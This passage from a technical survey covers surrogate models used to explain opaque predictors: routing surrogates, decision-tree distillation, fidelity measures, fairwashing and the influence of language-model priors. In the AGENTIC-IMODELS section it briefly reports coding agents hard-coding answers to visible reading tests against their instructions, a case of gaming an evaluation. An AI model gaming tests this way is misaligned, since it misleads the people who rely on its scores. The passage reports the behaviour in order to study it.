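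EPB was also the closest in the other four settings. Its lead on the travelling-salesman task is larger than it looks, because choosing the nearest unvisited city matched about 83% of decisions in the good tours that Duan and colleagues analysed. If that also holds for POMO's routes, the other surrogates captured little beyond this rule.

Even so, at 94.1% agreement the surrogate differs from POMO on about six choices in a route of 100 stops, so it will rarely copy a whole route. It can still find one of similar length. When POMO and the surrogate each tried many starting points and kept their best route, the difference in length fell to 0.07%. Comparing route lengths is therefore closer to measuring accuracy than fidelity.

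Much of the result comes from revising the programs. When the programs were a fixed set written by experts and only the router was trained, the routes were 16.0% longer than POMO's.

### Patterns in the programs

The surrogate for POMO has 14 programs for the travelling-salesman task and 20 for the 50-stop delivery task. The travelling-salesman programs give extra weight to isolated cities and cities on the edge of the map early in a tour, then give more weight to the distance back to the start later on.

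In 200 delivery problems, the router's weights shifted in three phases. The surrogate first gave more weight to programs that organise customers by direction from the depot. It then gave more weight to programs that serve distant customers while the vehicle is nearby or that fill the remaining capacity, and towards the end to programs that pick up customers on the way back.

LEHD's programs emphasize short steps and the distance needed to close the tour more than POMO's do. This may not reflect a difference between the two networks, because Duan and colleagues gave POMO's programs information about how far the tour had progressed but gave LEHD's only the remaining cities. The programs may also draw on standard routing methods from the language model's training. Removing the networks' names and background from the prompts hardly changed route quality in the two settings tested, but the model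 still had its general knowledge of routing.

### Knockouts and counterfactuals

In the knockout test, Duan and colleagues removed the program with the largest weight and rescaled the remaining weights. This changed the surrogate's choice of next stop 94% of the time for POMO's travelling-salesman programs, 98% for LEHD's and 65% for POMO's delivery programs. Removing one of the other programs at random changed it less than 1% of the time.

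This shows that the program with the largest weight usually determines the surrogate's choice, so the weights are a fair guide to how the surrogate works. It can't show that POMO uses the same rule, because the test doesn't involve running POMO, and a surrogate that matched POMO badly could also pass.

The counterfactual tests do involve the original networks. In one, Duan and colleagues took a city that the surrogate seemed to choose because it was isolated and moved it closer to its nearest unvisited neighbour, without changing its distance from the current city. As a control, they moved it equally far in the opposite direction. If isolation matters, the preference for the city should be weaker after the first move than after the second. The table shows how often each model responded as predicted in this test and three similar ones.

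| Reason for choosing a stop | Surrogate | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| On the edge of the remaining cities (POMO) | 83% | 84% |
| Isolated from other cities (LEHD) | 71% | 76% |
| On the way back to the depot (POMO) | 87% | 83% |
| Close to a lot of unmet demand (POMO) | 97% | 56% |

In the last row, moving demand away from the chosen customer changed the surrogate's top choice in 43% of cases but POMO's in only 10%, so this program seems to describe the surrogate much better than it describes POMO.

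The results in the other three rows are encouraging but not conclusive. Duan and colleagues tested only situations in which the surrogate and the network already chose the same stop. Also, returning later for an isolated city adds a long detour, so any good route planner might respond to isolation, whatever rule it uses. Duan and colleagues conclude only that the explanations partially reflect the network's behaviour. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) take a complementary approach in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, examining what such networks represent internally.

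### Editing the programs by hand

Both POMO and its surrogate do badly when all the cities lie in a thin diagonal band, where a good route goes out along one side and back along the other. Reading the surrogate's 14 programs revealed that they all favour nearby cities and none leaves any for the way back, which is probably why the surrogate fails. Duan and colleagues added three programs that keep to one side and penalised the original 14 for breaking the pattern, without changing the router.

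On new maps of this kind, the surrogate's routes were 24.2% longer than those of LKH, a strong conventional solver, before the edit and 7.0% longer after it. POMO's routes were 38.2% longer than LKH's, and applying the same rule to POMO's output only reduced this to 36.9%.

The edit shows that people can understand the programs well enough to improve them, but the edited surrogate is no longer meant to imitate POMO. Even before the edit, the surrogate's routes were much shorter than POMO's on these maps, so it had failed to reproduce part of POMO's weakness. The same happened with 500 cities, where its routes were 14.6% shorter. Such a surrogate is useful for finding good routes, but it would explain little about why POMO fails on large maps, because it doesn't fail in the same way.

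### The router is opaque too

The surrogate makes no language-model calls, but it is only partially interpretable. A reader can see that the router gave one program most of the weight at a particular stop and can check that program's calculation, but can't see why the router chose it.

The router also seems to need some complexity. With a fixed set of programs, a one-layer router produced routes 16.3% longer than POMO's, while deeper routers produced routes 8.7% to 11.6% longer. Duan and colleagues suggest replacing the router with a program, but note that the program would have to be expressive enough.

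The usual surrogate for POMO on 100 cities had 537 statements of code. Limiting each program to at most two basic quantities, such as distance and direction, cut this to 51. The routes were still within 0.6% of the length of POMO's when both searched from many starting points. Duan and colleagues report route lengths for these simpler surrogates, but not how often their decisions match POMO's.

### Decision trees fitted to policies

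A decision tree has no router to explain, and fitting one to a policy needs no language model. The classic method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced:

1. Run f and record its decision in each situation.
2. Fit a tree to these decisions with CART, giving more weight to situations in which a bad decision would be costly.
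3. Run the tree and record what f would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these decisions to the data, fit a new tree and repeat. Keep the best tree.

Step 3 matters because one mistake can take the tree into situations that f never visits. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues fitted about 40,000 surrogates to policies for games and simulated robots in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). Fitting the surrogate to situations it visited as well as those f visited worked better than using only those f visited.

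Trees also make proofs easier. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and found a case where it did. They made the paddle slightly longer and then proved that the tree never loses. A similar proof for EPB would have to cover the neural router.

A common drawback of these programs is their size. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees of depth 15 had about 1,800 internal nodes per agent. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut a tree for landing a spacecraft from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average reward fell from 237 to 206. However, they checked each cut against the reward rather than the original policy's decisions.

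A tree can also perform better than the network it imitates while using different information. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a network that controls a simulated power grid. The tree agreed with the network's top choice in 78.3% of test situations and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how they were connected.

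CART can only test the features it is given. A language model can write code for new features, such as the cost of going through two more cities and back to the start, which may be why EPB did so much better than the tree on routes. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) had already searched for programs that imitate a policy, for a simulated racing car and without a language model.

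### Program Distillation

*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, November 2026) revises programs to raise their scores on a task rather than to match a neural network's decisions. Language models wrote control programs for 27 tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. The language model starts with a basic program, proposes changes and receives feedback on how well each version performs. The procedure keeps a new version only if it scores higher.

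Under the standard procedure, Claude Opus 5 produced the best programs, which averaged 0.728 out of 1, compared with 0.204 for the basic programs. Neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 0.656. Programs from five of the ten language models scored higher than these networks. Taking the best of five parallel runs for each task raised GLM-5.3's score from 0.718 to 0.746.

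Zheng and colleagues describe the language model as a teacher whose knowledge passes into the program. To support this, they kept one model in charge of the experiments and changed the one that proposed programs. Average scores were 0.718 and 0.705 with the two stronger proposers and about 0.64 with the two weaker ones. In runs that improved at all, the first successful change supplied a median of 91% of the total gain, which fits the idea that the language model often begins with a good strategy. But language models that are better at programming would probably write better programs whether or not we call this distillation.

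No step compares the program's actions with those of the language model or any other policy, so the program is readable but isn't a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from ordinary distillation. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for its method, which also revises programs to increase reward. Such a program can show one way to balance a pole, but not how a PPO network does it, because the language model was never given the network's decisions.

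## Measuring whether the surrogate follows the model and whether a reader can follow the surrogate

EPB's surrogate chose the same next stop as POMO 94.1% of the time, but always choosing the nearest city might match POMO about 83% of the time. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its formula, its test inputs and a baseline. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity doesn't help if nobody can follow it. Simulatability is how well a reader, human or machine, can predict a model's outputs from its written form alone.

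### Three measures of fidelity

Researchers can measure fidelity with the usual accuracy scores by calculating them against f's outputs, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of m test inputs on which f and g give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

If f returns a number, such as log-odds, R² compares the surrogate's squared errors with the variation in f's own outputs. With f̄ for the average of those outputs,

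$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

A perfect match gives 1, and a surrogate that always answers f̄ gives 0. The mean absolute difference gives the average size of the error in the output's own units:

$$\text{mean absolute difference} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big|$$

The three can disagree. The table shows invented log-odds of default for four applicants. The model predicts default when the log-odds are above 0.

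| Applicant | f | g | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

R² is 0.97 and the mean absolute difference is 0.3, but agreement is only 75%, because g puts applicant 3 on the opposite side of the cut-off from f. A surrogate that doubled each of f's outputs would have 100% agreement, but its R² would be 0 and its mean absolute difference would be 1.5.

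R² also depends on how varied the test inputs are. On applicants 2 and 3 alone, the mean absolute difference is still 0.3, but R² falls to 0.72. Comparing R² values from different sets of inputs is therefore risky.

In the stroke study, Liu and Yang reported both measures. The mean absolute difference over all 32 models was 0.126 for GPT-6 Astra's surrogates and 0.186 for the analyst's. For the neural networks, the average for Astra's surrogates was 0.269, although R² was 0.941. An error of that size could turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%, or one of 10% into 13%.

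Agreement should be compared with a baseline when f gives one answer much more often than the other. If f predicts repayment for 90% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicts repayment agrees with f 90% of the time. Its F1 score for the default class, calculated against f's outputs, would be zero, showing that it never matches f's predictions of default.

### Real cases and invented combinations

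Suppose f refuses every applicant whose debt exceeds 45% of income, while g refuses every applicant with more than two missed payments. People with large debts often miss payments too, so the two rules usually lead to the same decision. The last two columns show the number of applicants in two test sets of 1,000 each (all numbers are invented).

| Debt above 45%? | More than two missed payments? | f | g | Real applicants | Invented applicants |
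|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refuse | refuse | 170 | 250 |
| yes | no | refuse | approve | 30 | 250 |
| no | yes | approve | refuse | 0 | 250 |
| no | no | approve | approve | 800 | 250 |
| Agreement | | | | 97% | 50% |

g appears to follow f very well on real applicants, but it does no better than chance on invented applicants spread evenly over the four combinations, because it contains none of f's rule.

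It seems best to report both figures separately, because they matter for different uses. The figure for real cases measures how often g would mislead people about the decisions that f actually makes. The figure for invented combinations matters when the population changes, or when an applicant asks whether paying off their debt would change the decision (g predicts that it wouldn't). But some invented combinations, such as pregnant men, never occur, and a surrogate shouldn't have to become longer to match f on them.

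Liu and Yang's test used real patients. This made it fairly demanding for Astra, which had only made-up patients to work with, whereas the analyst had fitted the competing surrogates to real patients from the training set.

For a local surrogate, somebody also has to decide how close the test inputs should be to the case in question. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) make this choice explicit. With only yes-or-no features, they draw a test input z with a probability that falls with the number of features, h, on which it differs from the case x:

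$$P(z) \propto e^{-\sigma h(z,\,x)}$$

At σ = 0, every combination is equally likely. With 20 features, a test input differs from x on an average of ten features at σ = 0 and about 2.4 at σ = 2. The same surrogate can therefore have high fidelity at one value of σ and low fidelity at another.

A surrogate with a low average error near a case may still not match the model f on the case itself. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME's formulas systematically failed to reproduce f's output for the case they were explaining. Their own methods require an exact match on that case, which sometimes makes the average error slightly larger.

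They also measure the relevance error, which is closer to what an applicant would want to know. If the explanation for an approval is "income of at least $65,000 and debt of at most 30% of income", the relevance error is how often f refuses applicants who meet both conditions. For a formula with k features, they prove that this error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, which here is an average squared error. With two features and a fidelity error of 2%, the limit is about 2.6% at σ = 2 but 8% at σ = 0.

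### Small groups that an average hides

In the loan example, 97% agreement conceals a group on which g is always wrong. The 30 applicants with high debt and few missed payments make up 3% of the real applicants:

$$0.97 \times 100\% + 0.03 \times 0\% = 97\%$$

The error also affects people who are likely to want an explanation. Since f refuses 200 of the 1,000 applicants, g fails to account for 15% of the refusals. Reporting agreement separately for refusals and approvals would show this without anyone having to guess which group to check.

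A random sample can also miss a small group altogether. If the group makes up a share p of the inputs, the chance that m random queries include none of its members is (1 − p)^m. For a group of 1% and 300 queries, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If a group makes up a fraction p of the inputs, it takes about 3/p random queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one member, or 3,000 for a group of 0.1%. By the same calculation, 300 queries with no disagreement between the surrogate and the model are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1%.

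A sample can include members of a small group and still be too small to show that the surrogate fails on them. A sample of 300 inputs contains, on average, three members of a group that makes up 1% of the data. If the surrogate disagrees with the model on all three, agreement falls by one percentage point. That is less than the margin of error, which is about two points for an agreement rate of 97% measured on 300 inputs.

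Invented inputs help here because they can make rare groups common. The group on which g fails makes up 3% of the real applicants but 25% of the invented ones. This is how Astra found the fault affecting older women farmers. Someone who already suspects that g fails on a particular group can generate 300 inputs inside it. If nobody suspects a particular group, there are many to search, since 25 yes-or-no features define 1,200 groups with two conditions each.

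### Faithful surrogates that tell different stories

Two surrogates can match f equally well and still give readers different accounts of it, sometimes by chance. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out in *Approximation Trees* that refitting a surrogate tree to a new sample of inputs may change the tree, even though f stays the same. They therefore generate enough inputs at each split to make the same split likely in a new sample.

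Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend this to any kind of readable model. They generate many candidate surrogates and group those with the same structure, such as trees that use the same feature at each split. They then compare the best candidates from different groups on n inputs. If d is the gap in average error between the winner and a competitor, and σ̂² is the variance of that gap on single inputs, the estimated chance that a new sample would prefer the competitor is

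$$p = P\left(Z > \frac{d\,\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2\hat\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. Suppose one tree splits first on debt and disagrees with f on 5.0% of inputs, while another splits first on missed payments and disagrees on 5.5%. Suppose also that on 6.5% of inputs exactly one of the trees matches f, which makes σ̂² about 0.065. With 1,000 inputs, p is 33%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 14,000 inputs, and if the gap were only 0.1 points it would take about 350,000. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum, at some cost in stability.

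More queries lead to the same tree being selected every time, but a tree with a different first split still fits f almost as well. A reader who sees only the selected tree won't know this.

A developer can also search for the surrogate that makes a model look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues named this practice in *Fairwashing* (2019) and produced rule lists that closely matched an unfair model but looked considerably fairer. In a larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues fitted surrogates to match an opaque model as closely as possible while keeping the surrogates' unfairness below a limit. One of their measures of unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a particular answer, such as predicting a high income for men and for women.

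Logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the opaque model still had a fidelity above 92% on income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit-card default. The income result seems the most telling because the opaque models there had a gap of 16 or 17 percentage points between men and women. The gap on the credit-card data was only 2 or 3 points, so halving it required little manipulation.

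A surrogate can have high fidelity and still understate the gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose f approves 40% of men and 24% of women, with equal numbers of each. A surrogate that approves 32% of women, and otherwise copies f, halves the gap from 16 percentage points to 8. It differs from f on 8% of women, which is 4% of all applicants, so its fidelity is 96%.

The manipulated surrogates did about as well on people outside the group used to fit them, so testing them on new data doesn't expose them either. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the full range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. An auditor who can query f can more simply measure the gap in f's own outputs.

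A surrogate can also unintentionally make f look tidier than it is. In one of the simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues, 92 of the 100 variables had no effect on the outcome. A surrogate called Node Harvest, which combines overlapping rules, typically used none of the 92, and the linear surrogate used about 24% of them. But the tree taken from the forest itself used all 92. Mairhöfer and colleagues favour surrogates that leave such variables out. That makes sense for explaining the data, but a surrogate for the forest should show that the forest relies on noise.

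### Should readable models replace surrogates?

Cynthia Rudin's objection to surrogates starts from their imperfect fidelity. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes, "Explanations must be wrong." If a readable surrogate matched the opaque model everywhere, nobody would need the opaque model, and a surrogate that doesn't match everywhere is wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of them.

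Rudin's second argument is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same reasons. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in the linear model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a nonlinear way that the linear model couldn't represent. She proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

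Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use readable models from the start, and she denies that this usually reduces accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good readable one exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

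The stroke study supports Rudin's claim about accuracy, although Liu and Yang didn't set out to test it. Their logistic regressions had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, and their neural networks had 0.791 and 0.789. But Rudin's claim is mainly about tables with meaningful features. On text, fine-tuned BERT beat Aug-GAM by 4 to 6 points.

The argument about the tenth of cases that g gets wrong is weaker when f's output is available. In the loan example, anyone who sees that f refused an applicant whom g would approve knows not to use g to explain that decision. But when the outputs match, they still can't tell whether g gives the right reason.

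Critics have made several other replies:

- **Some problems need opaque models.** *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that readable models can't adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average. *Stop comparing spells*, which is closer to Rudin's side, considers a hypothetical choice between a readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. Its first response is that such gaps often reflect too little investment in readable models.
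- **Readable models need explaining too.** *No silver bullet* argues that an explanation read directly off a readable model can contain conditions that make no difference. For example, a tree might test employment first and then refuse anyone with high debt on both branches. The path for one applicant would read "employed, with high debt", although employment didn't matter. Programs can find and remove such conditions efficiently for trees.
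- **Outsiders often can't choose the model.** A regulator, a journalist or a hospital may only be able to send queries to a commercial service. Rudin agrees that companies profit from secrecy and sees no way around this except through policy. Until such a policy exists, an outsider needs some way to describe what the service does.

Liu and Yang present Astra's long surrogates as descriptions people can test, and an audit can use them that way. If a term adds 0.03 to the log-odds for each year after 70, an auditor can query f with otherwise identical patients aged 72 and 82 and check whether the log-odds differ by 0.3. A mistaken term wastes a few of the auditor's queries, but it could do much more harm to a defendant if a court used the same surrogate to justify a sentence. Rudin's objection therefore seems right about justifying individual decisions, especially when the developer could have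 used a readable model, but it doesn't rule out surrogates as a source of hypotheses for an audit.

### A language model as the test reader

A reader who uses g to predict f can go wrong because g differs from f or because the reader makes a mistake in following g. Suppose a long surrogate matches f 97% of the time, but readers work out its answer correctly only 70% of the time. A short one matches f 90% of the time, and readers follow it correctly 95% of the time. For yes-or-no outputs and independent errors, a reader predicts f correctly when both steps are right or both are wrong:

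$$\text{long: } 0.97 \times 0.70 + 0.03 \times 0.30 = 0.69$$

$$\text{short: } 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The less faithful surrogate gives readers a better idea of what f will do. Counts of terms and leaves are hard to compare, so a more direct test of readability is to show someone the model and ask them what it will predict.

In AGENTIC-IMODELS (May 2026), Singh and colleagues give this test to a language model and have coding agents design models that pass it. An agent such as Claude Code or Codex edits a Python class that fits a model to data, makes predictions and prints a description of itself. After each change, a program measures how well the new class predicts on 65 data sets and how many reading tests it passes. The agent records both results and tries another idea. Nine main runs produced 467 new model classes.

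In each reading test, a program generates data from a known function, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and fits the model to them. GPT-4o then receives only the printed description and a question. The program marks the answer right or wrong, with some tolerance for numerical answers.

The 200 tests cover six kinds of question:

| | Tests | What GPT-4o has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Say which features matter and in which direction |
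| Point simulation | 43 | Predict the output for a given input |
| Sensitivity | 32 | Say how the output changes when an input changes |
| Counterfactuals | 28 | Find the input that gives a certain output |
| Structure | 28 | Answer questions about the model's size and regions |
| Complex functions | 37 | Predict outputs when the data contain thresholds, curves or interactions |

Singh and colleagues let the agents see 43 of these tests during the search and held back the other 157. Identifying the most important feature is evidently much easier than predicting what a model will do. Among the 43 tests, GPT-4o named the most important feature correctly 97% of the time, averaged over all the models, but it predicted the output correctly only 27% of the time when the data came from a linear function of five features with mixed signs.

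Some agents wrote the test answers into their models, although the printed instructions prohibited it. These models, most of them from Codex at its highest effort setting, printed answers to the 43 visible tests as part of their descriptions. Their much lower scores on the hidden tests exposed this.

Changing the reader also changes the scores. Scores were generally lower with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o, partly because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the description didn't contain the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. TabPFN's score fell to about zero with GPT-5.4. The two readers' scores still had a correlation of 0.83, so models that were easier for one reader to follow were generally easier for the other.

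### Models that print one formula and run another

The table shows some of the results on the hidden tests. To score prediction, Singh and colleagues ranked all the models on each data set and scaled each model's average rank so that 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| | Prediction rank | Hidden tests passed | What makes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% | A large neural network |
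| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | Hinge terms plus a hidden additive model |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | An additive model plus a hidden random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | Hidden boosted trees |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 78% | Hinge terms |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 71% | The printed tree, which has four leaves |
| Ordinary linear regression and a small tree | 0.60–0.82 | 66–69% | The printed model |

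Among existing models, those that predicted better were harder to read. HingeEBM appears to be an exception, since it predicts almost as well as TabPFN and passes four times as many tests. It does this by printing only a linear equation, as the last column shows. When the equation's errors contain enough of a pattern, HingeEBM's predictions also include an explainable boosting machine fitted to those errors.

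In one example, the data came from a function that rises by 1.5 for each unit of x₂ above zero but only 0.3 below zero. HingeEBM printed

$$y = 1.9688\,x_0 + 0.5194\,x_1 + 1.5351\,x_2 - 0.1190$$

under the heading "Ridge Regression", which is the name of a different method. For x₀ = x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −2, a reader would calculate −3.2. The true function gives −0.6, and the hidden part of the model captures the bend that the equation leaves out.

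The printed equation is therefore a surrogate for an opaque predictor, and Singh and colleagues don't report its fidelity. The reading tests can't replace that measurement because they use simple artificial data, and some of them score answers against the function that generated the data instead of the model's predictions. A simplified equation can pass those tests even when the model would have predicted something else. Calculating R² between the printed equation and the model's predictions on the 65 real data sets would be straightforward.

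Singh and colleagues describe this separation openly and treat the display as part of the design. Of the ten models they highlight, at least four of the five that predict best use a hidden predictor. The others improve on linear regression by a smaller margin. HingeGAM, for example, has a rank of 0.49 and passes 78% of the tests, which is useful progress, but its rank is far from TabPFN's.

The new models did help AI agents analyse data. BLADE is a benchmark of 13 data sets, each with a research question and an expert analysis. GPT-4o scored the agents' analyses from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity by comparing them with the experts' analyses.

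| | Standard tools | With the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Scores rose in 51 of the 52 combinations of agent and data set. Recommending an existing package of readable models to the agents made little difference, so the recommendation alone doesn't explain the gain. The weakest agent improved the most. On a set of mortgage applications, HingeEBM's printed coefficients drew attention to a small effect of gender that agents using standard tools had handled less well.

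BLADE's questions, however, are about the data, not about a fitted model. A printed equation can summarise a data set well and still misdescribe the underlying predictor. For someone explaining f, the gains on BLADE are evidence that agents can use these descriptions, but not that the descriptions are faithful.

### What is known about human readers

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their scores reflect what people can read, and leave this to future user studies. Language models may read some surrogates better than people do and others worse. A person may get bored working through twenty coefficients, which isn't a problem for a language model. But people can take in a curve at a glance, and the explainable boosting machine normally shows its contributions as graphs. In the reading tests it had to print them as text, which probably explains part of its low scores.

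Koriche and colleagues cite psychology studies in which people could hold about seven separate items in short-term memory but could handle only four or five interacting variables. By that rough standard, Astra's surrogates for the stroke models are far too long to follow in one's head.

People did benefit from MaNtLE's sentences and from GPT-4V's rules for the Palworld creatures, but those explanations were much shorter. Neither experiment shows how quickly people's performance would fall as a surrogate gets longer. To find out, researchers could give people surrogates of different lengths for the same opaque model f and ask them to predict f's outputs on new cases. They would need to score the predictions against f's outputs, since a reader can follow the surrogate g perfectly and still be wrong about f.

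## When the surrogate reflects the language model's own beliefs

A language model that writes a surrogate usually has information about the subject before it sees any of f's outputs. For example, it can predict that missed payments raise the risk of default. If f treats missed payments the same way, the surrogate will be right about f even if the language model ignored f's outputs. But if a coding error makes f predict a lower risk for people who have missed payments, a surrogate that still gives missed payments a positive weight describes lending in general rather than f, and hides an error the bank needs to know about.

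A language model can bring prior knowledge into an explanation through the names of the features, its choice of what to propose, the inputs that nobody queried, and the prose it adds to a correct surrogate.

### Feature names

Kumar and colleagues measured how much names matter to CLIPPER, in which a language model proposes rules one at a time, by replacing the names of the datasets, features, categories and outcomes in eight tables with meaningless codes. With 250 training examples, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. They see this as a strength of the method, because it suggests that the language model's knowledge of the subject helps it find good rules. The effect is small, probably because CLIPPER tests every rule on all the training data before accepting it. If f had supplied the labels, the same experiment would measure how much of the surrogate's fidelity depended on names.

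Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, removed prior knowledge in steps. Their method starts with a simple model fitted to data, such as a linear regression. A language model reads the cases with the largest errors and suggests what the simple model may be missing. It then writes a formula to add to the simple model and revises it up to ten times. One task was to use the concentrations of ingredients in a test-tube mixture to predict how much protein the mixture produces. The linear model's predictions were too low when NAD (which helps supply energy) and spermidine (which boosts protein production) were both high, so the language model added a term that multiplies the two concentrations.

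The table shows the share of the variation in protein yield that each version explained.

| | R² | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model without corrections | 0.412 | |
| Corrections, with the real names | 0.648 | 100% |
| Codes instead of names | 0.571 | 67% |
| Codes, no description of the subject, and a smaller language model | 0.527 | 49% |
| Real names attached to the wrong columns | 0.487 | 32% |

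Two-thirds of the gain remained without names, so most of the gain came from the data. The 49% is harder to interpret because Rezaei and Krishnan also switched the language model to Llama-3-8B. A separate comparison kept the real names but started from a stronger base model, with an R² of 0.579. In that comparison, Llama-3-8B raised R² to only 0.62, while Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it to 0.73. Much of the further drop may therefore come from using a weaker model rather than from removing knowledge.

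Mislabeling the columns did more harm than leaving them unnamed. In three of five runs, the language model's explanation described chemistry that didn't match the real ingredients. One run produced the usual account, in which NAD and spermidine reinforce each other and the effect of folinic acid levels off. But the columns with those three names held folinic acid, HEPES (a buffer) and NAD.

Three language models acting as judges rated these explanations almost as readable as the correct ones (4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.3) but less plausible (2.4, compared with 3.9). In a larger set of 100 corrections with wrong names, two human raters marked 80 as inconsistent with the true features, while the individual language model judges marked 55 to 69. This is encouraging, but readers can notice such a mismatch only if they know what the columns contain.

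The same thing could happen with an opaque model f if a software update swapped its income and debt columns. Then f would treat income as debt, and a language model that relied on the column names would describe f as it worked before the update.

### Features that nobody proposes

A fitting program can only give weights to the features on its list. Suppose the hospital's readmission model f relies on the length of the discharge note, because doctors write more about complicated patients. A language model asked for useful questions would probably propose ones about heart failure, living alone and follow-up appointments. The answers are correlated with note length, so g, whose weights are fitted to f's outputs, may match f on most patients. But g has no feature for note length, so it can't explain why f gives a high risk to a healthy patient whose doctor wrote three pages.

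Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, used a selection step that would cause this problem in a surrogate. For tables with more than 15 features, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the 15 most relevant based on the features' descriptions. This is a reasonable shortcut for predicting outcomes, but in a surrogate for f, it would tend to remove any feature that f uses but experts wouldn't expect it to use.

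The prompt can also narrow the choice of formula. Rezaei and Krishnan's prompt required every formula to contain nonlinear effects and interactions. With a neutral version that also allowed a linear effect or no effect, R² fell only from 0.648 to 0.634, and the term for NAD and spermidine appeared in four of five runs instead of all five. The requirement therefore seems to have done little harm on these data, but if f were linear, it would push the language model towards terms that f doesn't have.

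### Inputs that nobody queried

Suppose a language model queries the bank's model, f, with applicants aged 25 to 65 and finds that the risk falls steadily with age. It writes a surrogate that continues this trend past 65. But f had almost no training data on people over 70 and gives them a very high risk. The surrogate's predictions for 80-year-olds come from the language model's assumption that the trend continues, and readers can't tell from the formula whether f's outputs support that part of it.

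Geng and colleagues found that letting a language model choose its own queries helped less as the hidden programs became more complex. An agent may therefore leave larger gaps in its account of complex models, which are the ones that most need explaining.

Rezaei and Krishnan took readable formulas learned from one batch of protein experiments and applied them, unchanged, to eight others. The formulas improved on the base model in 95.3% of tests on the four batches with the same protocol, but in only 2.7% on the four with another protocol and different ranges of ingredients. Two correction methods that use no language model also did worse on the second group, but still improved on the base model in 13.5% and 17.4% of tests there. A formula that reads like a law of chemistry gives the impression that it holds for any mixture, yet these formulas failed more sharply than the corrections with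 no chemical explanation. A second starting batch gave a similar split, 89.3% against 4.5%.

A partial remedy is to publish the range of queried inputs next to the surrogate. A reader assessing an 80-year-old applicant could then see that nobody had checked the formula at that age.

### Prose added to a correct surrogate

A language model can give a false explanation of a surrogate even when the surrogate is perfect. Most experiments on this use SHAP, which gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered one prediction. Few loan applicants can interpret a value such as +0.135, so developers have language models explain the numbers in a few paragraphs.

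Suppose the SHAP table correctly shows that a loan at another bank lowered an applicant's risk, because f learned that such applicants had already passed another bank's checks. A language model might still wrongly say in its letter that the other loan counted against the applicant, since that is what people expect.

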